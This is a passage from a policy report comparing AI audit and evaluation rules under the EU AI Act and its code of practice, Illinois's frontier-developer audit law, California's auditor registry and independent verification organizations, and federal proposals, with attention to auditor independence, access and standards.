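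The amendments move most requirements for AI in machinery into the EU's machinery law. The Commission must add equivalent safety rules there by August 2028.

### External evaluators of general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, don't go through either procedure in Article 43. If a model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", its developer must evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, and reduce the risks found. The Act presumes a model is this powerful if its training used more than 10^25 calculations.

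The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet these duties. Its chapter on safety and security covers four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over AI, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people.

Signatories commit to having independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to testing it themselves. The evaluators need expertise in the risk and in testing models, adequate information security, and a willingness to protect commercial secrets. Signatories must give them enough access, information, time and other resources. Signatories may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass the evaluators' tests.

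A signatory may go without external evaluators in two situations:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model with regard to the risk in question. For example, a small update to a model that the developer has fully assessed might qualify.
- The developer has searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and hasn't found a qualified evaluator. It must then take the added uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

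In either case, the developer must explain in its report to the AI Office why it used no external evaluators. Both exceptions are understandable, since qualified evaluators are scarce. But the developer initially judges whether its own model is similar enough, and a developer that offers too little time or money may get no qualified responses.

External evaluators don't necessarily determine whether the developer complies with the Code, so their work is an evaluation rather than an audit. The developer decides whether the overall risk is acceptable.

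The Code also covers assurance inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. This allows for an internal audit department like the one Gomez and colleagues propose, alongside the external evaluators.

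Following the Code helps a developer show that it complies with the Act, but doesn't create a presumption of conformity. Only a harmonised standard can create that presumption, and by October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested such a standard for general-purpose models.

### The AI Office's own evaluations

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself instead of relying on evaluators that the developer chose. It can do this to judge compliance when the documents it has obtained aren't enough, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint independent experts to do the work and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

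A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can also require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers took effect in August 2026.

An evaluation by the AI Office is closer to an inspection than an audit, and the evaluators don't depend on the developer for future work. But the Office doesn't have to evaluate every model or approve models before release, so a dangerous model could reach the public before the Office examines it.

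### Is a self-assessment an audit?

Internal control resembles a first-party audit because the recruitment vendor examines a defined subject against the Act's requirements, uses documents as evidence and signs a conclusion.

Annex VI doesn't require the people who check a system to be separate from those who built it, although internal auditors should be separate from the people whose work they audit. An engineer who trained a ranking model could write its documentation, check that documentation and prepare the declaration for a manager to sign. Accountants would not call this assurance, because the vendor is checking its own system.

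Letting vendors assess their own systems has good practical justifications. It is cheaper, particularly for a small company that would otherwise have to pay an outside assessor after each substantial modification. The vendor also knows the system better. Its engineers have complete access to the model and data, remember which experiments failed and can test every version, while an outsider might see one version for a few weeks. Self-assessment also avoids disclosing trade secrets to outsiders.

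According to the Act's recitals, the EU also limited outside assessment, at least at first, because professional certifiers had experience with product safety but less with the different risks of AI. If every recruitment and credit-scoring tool needed a notified body, many vendors might wait months for an inexperienced assessor. Supporters of this limit can add that providers risk a fine if they make a false declaration, since authorities can demand the documentation.

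The threat of a fine is weaker than the maximum suggests, though. For a vendor with a turnover of €400 million, the maximum fine for breaching a provider's duties is €15 million. If the vendor thinks there is a 1% chance that an authority will catch a problem, the expected fine is at most €150,000. Postponing a launch by a month to fix the problem could easily cost more.

An honest vendor can also mislead itself. Suppose a biased tool has a 20% chance of passing any one fairness test by luck, and the vendor tries five independent tests. Its chance of passing at least one is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Engineers who believe in the product may convince themselves that the test it passed was the right one. The vendor could prevent this by choosing the test in advance, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for auditors, but Annex VI doesn't require it to.

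*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) distinguishes how auditable a provider is from how much independent capacity exists to check it, and argues that adding documents to a process the provider controls does not necessarily amount to independent verification. An authority or outside auditor would have little to examine without such documents, but the documents help only if someone outside the company reads them.

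The Annex VI procedure is therefore better called a "self-assessment" than an "audit". A vendor could turn it into a first-party audit by assigning it to employees who had no part in building the tool and who report to the board. The name matters because an employer who hears that a recruitment tool has passed an "audit" may assume that an outsider examined it. The CE mark can help the employer tell, because a notified body's identification number must follow the mark if that body was responsible for the assessment.

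## Illinois's annual audit of frontier developers

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. In the EU, by contrast, most providers of high-risk AI may assess their own systems. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that California and New York already had safety laws for such developers, but neither state requires an annual independent audit.

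Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill, while several technology trade groups opposed it. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, and lists no House amendments. The Senate's text, which the Illinois General Assembly publishes, has the same audit clause as the enacted law.

### Which developers need an audit

A frontier developer is a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 calculations and then fine-tuned with another 2 × 10^25 would cross the 10^26 threshold.

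Only a "large" frontier developer needs an audit. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. A developer whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2028 would qualify in January 2029 and need an auditor from about April.

The Act covers "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. An auditor therefore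 doesn't have to examine whether a chatbot discriminates or makes its users emotionally dependent.

### What the auditor must judge

The auditor examines whether the developer complied with Section 10 of the Act. Under this section, a large frontier developer must:

- write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages catastrophic risk, including risk from models it uses only internally;
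- review the framework every year, and publish any material change and the reason for it within 30 days;
- publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments;
- send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework.

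The Act doesn't require the auditor to test a model, although Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes audits that examine "model risks and mitigations". The core of the audit is a check of the developer against its own framework, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes, but Section 10 also covers the developer's public statements and its reports to the state. Because Section 10 contains the rules on hiring the auditor, auditors have to check that their own appointment was lawful.

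Section 15 separately requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and the audit does not cover this requirement. An auditor might still discover a missing report, because the framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" and explain any material deviations. The Act defines neither term. A developer that runs 11 of the 12 monthly security tests its framework promises would seem to have substantially complied, unless the missed test was due just before it released its most dangerous model. The Act also doesn't specify whether the audit must provide reasonable or limited assurance, so two auditors could do very different amounts of work and reach the same conclusion.

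The report must also assess internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have enough authority to carry out the framework. This requires more than checking whether the developer completed the tasks it promised. For example, the auditor should notice if the head of safety has the formal power to delay a release but the chief executive has overruled every attempt to use it.

The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit. The duties to follow a framework and to retain an auditor also begin on the same day, so auditors will have little compliance to examine in January 2028. The first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

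### Can an auditor object to a lax threshold?

Suppose a developer uses a harmless substitute to test whether its model helps beginners with a difficult step in making a biological weapon. The beginners' success rate is 5% without the model and 60% with it. The developer's framework requires extra safeguards only if at least 90% succeed with the model. The developer publishes its framework and a summary of the result, then releases the model without extra safeguards.

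The auditor would probably have to conclude that the developer complied. Section 10 requires the framework to describe how the developer defines its thresholds, but doesn't set a minimum strictness for them. The law firm Akerman compares this approach to securities law, in which companies must disclose risks and investors judge them. On its face, the Act doesn't let Illinois decide which models are good or bad.

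An auditor who thinks the threshold is reckless can still object in some ways. If the developer announced that its model added no meaningful biological risk, the auditor could call this misleading, since the success rate rose twelvefold. But the developer could avoid this objection by publishing the figures without any reassurance. The auditor could also criticise the developer's controls if the people who chose the threshold were the same people who wanted to release the model.

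The Act lists what the report must contain but doesn't forbid additions. The auditor could therefore write that the threshold is too high, and the developer could redact this only for a permitted reason, such as public safety. The criticism might embarrass the developer, but it wouldn't change the conclusion on compliance, and the developer could hire another auditor the following year.

An accountant following ISAE 3000, a professional standard, must refuse criteria that would lead to a misleading report. However, ISAE 3000 presumes that criteria in law are suitable, and Illinois law requires the developer to follow its own framework. An accountant could argue that this presumption doesn't extend to a threshold the developer set itself, but nobody has tested that argument.

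The developer can also change the threshold. If a later model helped 92% of beginners succeed, the developer could raise the threshold to 95%, provided it published the change and a justification within 30 days. The auditor could report the suspicious timing, but the Act doesn't prohibit the change.

Auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act face a similar problem when platforms define what counts as a "timely" response to complaints. But that law requires platforms to respond in a timely way, so a strict auditor can reject a platform's definition. Illinois's law does not require developers to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level.

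A framework with precise promises is also easier to violate than a vague one. A developer that promises to pause training within 24 hours of a dangerous result will break its framework if it takes 30 hours, while one that says it "may" consult experts can't break that promise. Without substantive standards for frameworks, the audit therefore gives developers a reason to promise less. The NYU centre notes that several developers already make vague commitments of this kind and warns that auditors can't meaningfully check them. It wants other states to set substantive standards.

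### Access to evidence

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. New York City's law on hiring tools gives auditors no such right. But the Illinois Act doesn't specify who decides what is necessary if the developer and auditor disagree.

The Act gives auditors access to "materials" but doesn't expressly mention employees, computer systems or the models themselves. An auditor could reasonably argue that assessing internal controls requires interviews, and that checking a developer's test results may require access to the model. A developer could reply that it has to provide only materials. EU law avoids this dispute for large platforms by listing staff, premises and systems.

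To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and sign a confidentiality agreement. It may also restrict note-taking and copying, and stop the auditor from keeping or removing materials. Some of these limits are sensible, because a stolen file about a model's ability to help with weapons could be dangerous. But auditors need records of their work to defend their conclusions and to let others check them. If an auditor reads 300 test reports and leaves with no notes, a second auditor can't tell whether the first one overlooked something. The developer could store the auditor's notes in a secure room, but it would then control the evidence of how well the auditor worked.

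Another weakness is that the Act requires the developer to keep the audit report but not the records an auditor would need to write one. If the framework requires the head of safety to approve each release, a memo dated two days before a March release is good evidence of approval, and much stronger than an explanation someone writes in November after the auditor asks for it. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) similarly criticizes a federal bill, arguing that oversight begins too late unless companies record events as they happen. An Illinois auditor could treat missing records as a failure of internal control, but by then the evidence would be gone.

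### Independence from the developer

A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The report must name everyone who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain how the auditor manages such conflicts.

These rules would stop a developer from hiring a firm that owns its shares, but they leave out several protections that other audit rules or proposals contain:

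- The same auditor may stay indefinitely, whereas the EU limits auditors of large platforms to ten consecutive years.
- There is no cooling-off period, so someone who left the developer's safety team last month could lead the audit.
- There is no express ban on consulting. A firm could help write a framework in spring and audit it in autumn.
- One developer could provide most of an audit firm's income.

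The requirement that the audit be "independent" may fill some of these gaps. Professional rules might require an accountant who had written the framework to decline the audit. An AI testing laboratory may have no such rules, so a developer that hired one could have more freedom.

It is also unclear what counts as a financial interest. Owning shares plainly does, but an evaluation laboratory might instead get free use of a developer's models or have been paid for earlier tests. The legislature probably didn't mean to include ordinary payments, because then nobody could audit the same company twice. It is harder to tell whether free model access worth millions of dollars counts.

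### Standards that don't yet exist

Audits must be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The first part of this phrase normally refers to US rules for auditing financial statements, which don't cover how to check a test of whether an AI model can help with biological weapons. The legislature didn't define the phrase or name a professional body whose standards it meant.

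The most workable reading is that auditors should follow standards written for this type of work, such as the AICPA's attestation standards or ISAE 3000. Auditors could apply these to a developer's framework, as they have applied them to platforms' duties in the EU. But these standards don't specify how many attempts to break a model's safeguards are enough, or whether skipping one test is a material deviation.

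An evaluation laboratory might interpret the phrase differently and follow common practice among AI evaluators. Both auditors could claim to comply, even if one spent a month interviewing staff and the other spent the month running tests.

An advantage of the open wording is that if accountants agree on a standard for auditing AI frameworks in 2029, auditors in Illinois may have to follow it without any change to the law. The risk is that a practice can become generally accepted because it is cheap. If the first few auditors only interview managers and read policies, later auditors could cite those reports as evidence of normal practice.

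The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act, has no express power to set audit standards. The NYU centre suggests that the agency publish non-binding guidance. A court might also have to interpret the phrase if the state's attorney general claimed that a developer's audit was too weak to count. The developer would face the penalty, because the Act sets none for auditors.

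### Can the law create its own auditors?

The harshest critics of the audit requirement think it is impossible to meet. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, told Illinois lawmakers that there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods for these audits. It asked them to remove the requirement, or to delay it until a study showed that there were enough qualified people.

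NetChoice is right that specialised standards are lacking, but its testimony overstates the problem. The Act does specify that auditors should assess compliance with Section 10. NetChoice also objected to a ban on models that pose "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and to a definition of child safety risk, but neither is in the enacted law or in the text the Senate had passed five days before the testimony.

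James and Chase Malackowski, who run an AI assurance company, agree in *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (The Korea Times, 2026) that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist". They write that accounting firms know how to audit a company but need to add expertise in frontier AI. Evaluation laboratories have that expertise but usually test models rather than certify compliance. No licence, registry or disciplinary board covers the people who would do this work.

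The Malackowskis argue that this isn't a flaw in the law, because professions often form after a new technology creates a need to measure it. In 1894, an insurance investigator opened a laboratory in Chicago to test electrical equipment, which was causing fires even though manufacturers insisted it was safe. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories. The securities laws of 1933 and 1934 helped build the auditing profession after the stock market crash. The Malackowskis would profit from a larger market for AI assurance, but their examples are a useful reply to the claim that auditors must exist before anyone can require audits.

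The NYU centre adds that the delay until 2028 gives developers and auditors time to prepare, and that the law will encourage people to develop methods and expertise. It also considers the task modest, since auditors don't have to decide whether a model is safe. This last argument is persuasive for much of the work, because an experienced accountant can already check whether a developer held a required meeting, ran a promised test or published a report on time.

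Demand alone is less likely to produce common audit criteria. In another of the Malackowskis' examples, the Chicago Board of Trade made grain easier to sell by defining standard grades and inspecting against them. Illinois requires audits but has not defined common criteria for them. The market is also small, because few companies train models at this scale and earn this much. An audit firm that loses one client may struggle to replace it, which makes the lack of a limit on how much a firm can depend on one client more serious.

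### Publication, redaction and penalties

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the state agency and the attorney general. The developer writes the summary, and the auditor doesn't have to confirm that it is fair. But a summary that misrepresents the developer's compliance may violate the ban on misleading statements.

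The developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. If the auditor found that hundreds of employees could copy a model's weights, the developer might redact the details for cybersecurity reasons, and the public might learn only that there was a problem with access to the model.

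The state may learn no more from the report than the public does. The attorney general and the agency can request access to it, but the Act allows the same redactions in their copy. Another clause requires the state to keep any unredacted reports secret, so the legislature evidently expected the state to have some. The attorney general might obtain one in a lawsuit, or a developer might volunteer it, but the Act gives the state no routine right to see it. Officials deciding whether to investigate a developer could therefore be unaware of the most serious findings.

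The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, which at least preserves it for a later investigation.

A developer that has no audit, breaks its own framework or makes a misleading statement can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at the second of their four assurance levels would cost at least about $1 million, so the penalty for skipping a first audit might be no more than the cost of a thorough one. Damage to the developer's reputation could be a stronger deterrent, especially if its competitors publish their reports.

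### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require large developers to publish and follow frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. DLA Piper (2026) considers the three states' laws very similar apart from the Illinois audit. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement too, but it was dropped during later negotiations, which the NYU centre attributes partly to industry influence.

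*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains why California's SB 53 lets developers design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that government bodies can check. AI changes so quickly that lawmakers may choose the wrong rules if they act early, but waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California still needs to strengthen the system for evaluating AI.

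A regulator that relies on disclosure may not notice if a developer quietly skips a test, but an Illinois auditor could discover the omission from the developer's records. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that, without strong third-party verification, California's law might be enforced only in fairly egregious cases. California's framework for AI auditors may make it easier for companies to find an auditor, but SB 53 doesn't require them to hire one.

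Illinois's audits could still help people in the other two states. A developer will probably use one framework for the whole country, and anyone can read the report it publishes for Illinois.

### Federal proposals

In June 2026, before the Illinois governor signed the law, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed similar audits in a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the draft would have required large developers to undergo audits twice a year by licensed "independent verification organizations", which would have received some protection from liability. The draft would also have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

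In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives, a separate bill that develops part of the draft. It contains two types of review. One closely follows the Illinois audit, and the other assesses whether a developer's safety measures are good enough.

| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act adequacy assessment |
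|---|---|---|---|
| Which frontier developers need it | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | In the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | In the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion |
| Main question | Did the developer substantially comply with Section 10? | Did the developer substantially comply with its framework? | Do the framework and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough? |
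| Access | Necessary materials | Necessary materials, records, staff and systems | Necessary materials, records, staff and systems |
| Frequency | Every year | Every year | Continuing, with a report at least every six months |
| Who licenses the auditor | Nobody | Nobody | An official in the Commerce Department |

The bill's spending test would cover companies that the Illinois law does not, such as a developer with $100 million in revenue that has spent $2 billion on AI. Instead of the accounting term in the Illinois law, the bill refers to generally accepted auditing "approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods", which is less confusing but no more precise.

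The bill deals with lax thresholds in two ways. The Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a developer could no longer choose everything itself. For the largest developers, a licensed organisation would also judge whether the framework and safeguards were adequate. In the biological weapons example, this organisation could reject the 90% threshold.

To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. It could lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. That risk would give it a reason to be strict that an auditor in Illinois may lack. It would send its reports to the official and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit them first.

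The assessment would be much harder than a compliance audit because, under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $5 billion in benefits and could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes, but at 1% the expected loss is $10 billion and it fails. No current test could reliably tell these probabilities apart. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains very difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to know.

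In September, OpenAI endorsed the proposal for independent reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

Other federal plans differ more from the Illinois audit. ML Strategies reports that an executive order in June set up a voluntary framework for models before release. In July the White House was considering an independent body modelled on FINRA, the financial industry's self-regulator, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). MeriTalk describes a proposal by Senator Marsha Blackburn for annual third-party audits, but these would cover political bias rather than catastrophic risk.

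The Illinois law lets a developer follow a federal law or guidance document instead if the state agency designates it as equivalent. The federal text must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, so a federal law modelled on California's would not qualify. Congress could also override the Illinois audit requirement by passing a ban on state AI laws, like the ban in the June draft, possibly before any developer has published a report.

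## California's registry of AI auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about who may audit AI and how auditors must behave. Neither law requires any company to have an audit. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) mentions "new audit requirements", but these apply to auditors. Illinois, by contrast, requires frontier developers to hire auditors but doesn't license the auditors.

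A California law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state. A second law, SB 813, lets the state designate some auditors as "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which must have demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks.

California's lawmakers had first tried to require audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 813* (2026), reports that earlier versions of SB 53 and of a law on companion chatbots contained audit requirements that were later removed, and that no bill requiring independent AI audits had yet become law. The analysis suggests that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit, which standards auditors must apply and who holds them accountable.

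### Which audits need a registered auditor

AB 1405, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines a "covered AI audit" as one that assesses internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct such an audit without registering.

For example, California requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts that includes referring them to a crisis line. If a company hires a firm to check this protocol, the firm is conducting a covered audit, even though no law requires the audit. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), the bill in 2025 covered only audits that a state statute required, and no such statute existed.

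A laboratory that tests whether the same chatbot gives wrong medical advice may not need to register if no California law requires controls against that. The boundary is harder to draw for frontier developers because SB 53 requires large ones to follow their own safety frameworks. Almost any safeguard promised in a framework is therefore arguably necessary to comply with state law. A laboratory that tests those safeguards might need to register, even if it considers its work an evaluation rather than an audit.

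The law also leaves unclear whether internal auditors must register. It defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses AI "on behalf of a third party", but its ban on unregistered audits applies to any person. The legislature probably didn't mean to make a company's own audit department register. The Government Operations Agency, which will run the registry, can clarify this by regulation.

### What an auditor must file

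Auditors must give the agency their contact details, any certifications they hold, a list of the California laws under which they conduct audits, and a description of their services in up to 500 words. They must also file a standard operating procedure that names any standards they apply, such as those from ISO or professional accountancy bodies, and describes the basis for any claims about the accuracy, reliability or validity of their methods. The agency publishes all of this, although auditors may redact trade secrets from the procedure.

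As amended, the 2025 bill would have required more than the final law. According to the Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405* (2025), auditors would have had to describe their protocols in enough detail for an outsider to assess whether their audits followed recognised standards, and to file documents supporting their claims. Under the final law, an auditor could perhaps comply by naming two standards and writing a paragraph about past projects.

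California's registry is closer to a public directory from which the state can remove people than to a licensing system. The law sets no exam or minimum experience, and the agency doesn't have to check an auditor's methods before issuing a registration number, though Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* calls the registry a "state licensing process".

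Auditors must display their state registration number on all advertising for covered audits. The agency's website must state that registration is not a recommendation or endorsement, but the advertisements don't have to say so. A chatbot company that sees the number in a brochure could easily assume that the state has tested the auditor.

Annual fees may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the system. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that the earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 100 auditors registered and their fees had to cover $5 million, each would pay $50,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that, but a laboratory with six employees might stop offering covered audits. The state could avoid this by paying part of the cost from general revenue.

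### The report and the records behind it

The auditor must give the audited company a report that contains:

- the scope, objectives and results of the audit, with the documentation needed to show the basis for the results;
- measures that would reasonably fix each deficiency, if appropriate;
- whether the company has put in place and followed its internal safety standards, as far as these are within the scope;
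- the audit's limitations, including anything within the scope that the auditor didn't assess;
- a signed and dated statement that the audit complied with AB 1405.

The limitations must include material gaps in evidence, information, systems or access. Suppose the auditor of the chatbot protocol asks for 12 months of conversation logs and the company supplies nine. The auditor must report the missing three months if the gap is material, and a reader can then ask whether the protocol failed during that time. This rule is useful because outsiders often can't tell how much a company let its auditor see.

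The law doesn't require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state. It also doesn't require an overall opinion or a stated level of assurance, so one auditor might write that the protocol works while another might only list test results.

Because auditors in California must suggest fixes, they may later have to audit their own suggestions. Certifiers of management systems avoid this problem because they are not allowed to suggest solutions. For example, a California auditor might recommend that a second model screen every conversation for signs of crisis, then audit that model a year later. The law bans auditors from evaluating anything they "materially designed", but a brief recommendation probably doesn't count as design, though a 40-page specification might.

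California requires auditors to keep their reports and the documentation behind the results for at least ten years. A firm that wants to use one audit to satisfy both California and Illinois may be unable to meet this requirement, because Illinois lets a developer stop its auditor from keeping materials.

### Self-review, job offers and former employees

An auditor may not have any financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence or objectivity. This rule is broader than the Illinois ban on financial interests and could cover, for example, a laboratory that depends on free access to a developer's models for its research. Reasonable payment for the audit doesn't by itself count as a prohibited interest.

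AB 1405 also sets three specific rules. The first bars an auditor from evaluating a system, process, control or assessment that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the company.

Second, people working on an audit may not look for, negotiate or accept a job with the audited company while the audit is under way, but they may apply the day after they finish. The 2025 bill would have made auditors wait 12 months, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* describes amendments that year to restrict the "revolving door" further. Under the final rule, an auditor who hopes to be hired the month after an audit still has a reason to be lenient.

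The third rule bars a firm from assigning someone to an audit if, in the previous 12 months, the audited company employed that person in a job with material responsibility for, or material participation in, the subject of the audit. An engineer who left the chatbot's safety team in March 2029 couldn't audit its crisis protocol until March 2030, but someone who left the payroll department could start immediately. The 2025 version had no such exception, so it would have excluded some people whose old jobs gave them no stake in the result.

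The rule on former employees doesn't mention outside consultants. If a consultant designed the protocol while working for another firm and then joined the audit firm, the self-review rule might not apply either, because the audit firm didn't design it. The general rule on independence would probably still prevent that person from leading the audit.

The members of an audit team must also together have the knowledge and skills the audit needs, including any specialised expertise. The agency can adopt further professional standards on independence, competence and conduct. It could use this power to restore the waiting period before auditors join a client, or to limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one company.

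### Complaints and removal

Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may then investigate, and a violation is grounds for removing the auditor from the registry and referring the case to the attorney general or another authority. Before removing an auditor, the agency must explain its reasons in writing and give the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. AB 1405 sets no fines, but removal would stop the auditor from selling covered audits.

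The agency depends on complaints, and the same dependence limited New York City's enforcement of its law on hiring tools. A company that receives an undeservedly clean report is unlikely to complain about it, and other people may never see the report. The auditor's employees are the most likely to complain. California's law bans auditors from silencing or retaliating against employees who report suspected violations.

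### Following standards that may not exist

Auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards" that suit the system or model, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The bill referred to generally accepted best practices until amendments in July 2025 replaced these with widely recognized standards. The qualification about availability came later.

Without the qualification, an auditor might break the law by auditing a type of AI for which nobody had written a suitable standard. But the qualification also leaves auditors with little guidance in those cases, when they need it most. An auditor of the crisis protocol could find standards on how to plan the work, document evidence and write a report, but might find none on how many test conversations to run.

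Suppose the protocol fails in 2% of the conversations in which it should act. An auditor who runs 50 random test conversations has about a 36% chance of seeing no failures, while one who runs 500 has a chance of less than one in 20,000. If no recognised standard sets a sample size, both auditors could truthfully sign the statement that they complied with AB 1405.

The auditor first decides which standards are appropriate and available, and the agency might review that decision if someone complains. The published operating procedures could help with that review. If they show that 25 of the 30 auditors who test crisis protocols use the same standard, the other five will find it harder to claim that none is available.

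### Why accountants can follow their own rules

Licensed accountants and accounting firms must also register. The law treats them as meeting its requirements on reports and independence if they comply with California's accountancy law and the AICPA's code of conduct and attestation standards, but their reports must still address "the subject matter required". Like other auditors, they must keep records for ten years and follow widely recognised standards.

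If the agency determines that an accountant has violated AB 1405, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. The law doesn't make clear whether the agency may also remove the accountant from the registry without waiting for the board.

The 2025 bill had no such exemption, and the Board of Accountancy warned the Senate Committee on Appropriations about inconsistent audits and overlapping oversight. CalCPA's *California Counts on California CPAs* (2026) called the profession's existing system of licences, ethics rules and quality controls a "plug-and-play framework" for AI and urged lawmakers not to rely on providers without comparable independence, standards and oversight.

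There is a good case for the exemption. Accountants already have detailed rules against self-review and conflicts of interest, and a second set could contradict the first. They also risk more than removal from a registry, because the board can act against the licence they need for all their audits.

The argument against the exemption for accountants is that it covers more than overlapping rules. Accountants also automatically satisfy the duty to follow any additional conduct standards that the agency adopts. If the agency decided in 2030 that no auditor may earn more than 15% of its income from one client, an evaluation laboratory would have to comply, but an accounting firm could apparently follow the AICPA's rules on such income instead, whatever those rules were. The state would then have the least control over some of the largest firms in the market.

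Accountants are also exempt from the state's explicit requirement for specialised expertise. The AICPA's code requires professional competence, which should lead an accountant with no experience of chatbots to hire an expert or decline the work. But an accountancy licence is not evidence that its holder can judge a safety test. CalCPA concedes that standards, criteria and assessment methods for AI assurance are still developing. The exemption would be easier to defend if it covered only matters on which accountants' rules are at least as strict as the state's.

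### Independent verification organizations

SB 813 adds a voluntary designation for auditors with more specialised skills. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria for becoming an IVO and to develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The law sets no deadline for designating the first IVO.

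An applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. This gives the agency something to examine before it approves anyone, unlike a registration under AB 1405. The agency must consider whether the applicant can:

- assess the risks of an AI system or model, and identify the metrics and methods behind that assessment;
- employ or hire people with enough technical expertise;
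- manage conflicts of interest;
- stay free of the assessed company's control and avoid depending on it for operations or management.

The assessed company may pay an IVO at market rates, but the payment must not depend on the result. In deciding when to suspend an IVO, the agency must consider factors such as conflicts of interest, false statements, poor documentation and cybersecurity lapses. IVOs must also report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and any funding changes that affect their independence.

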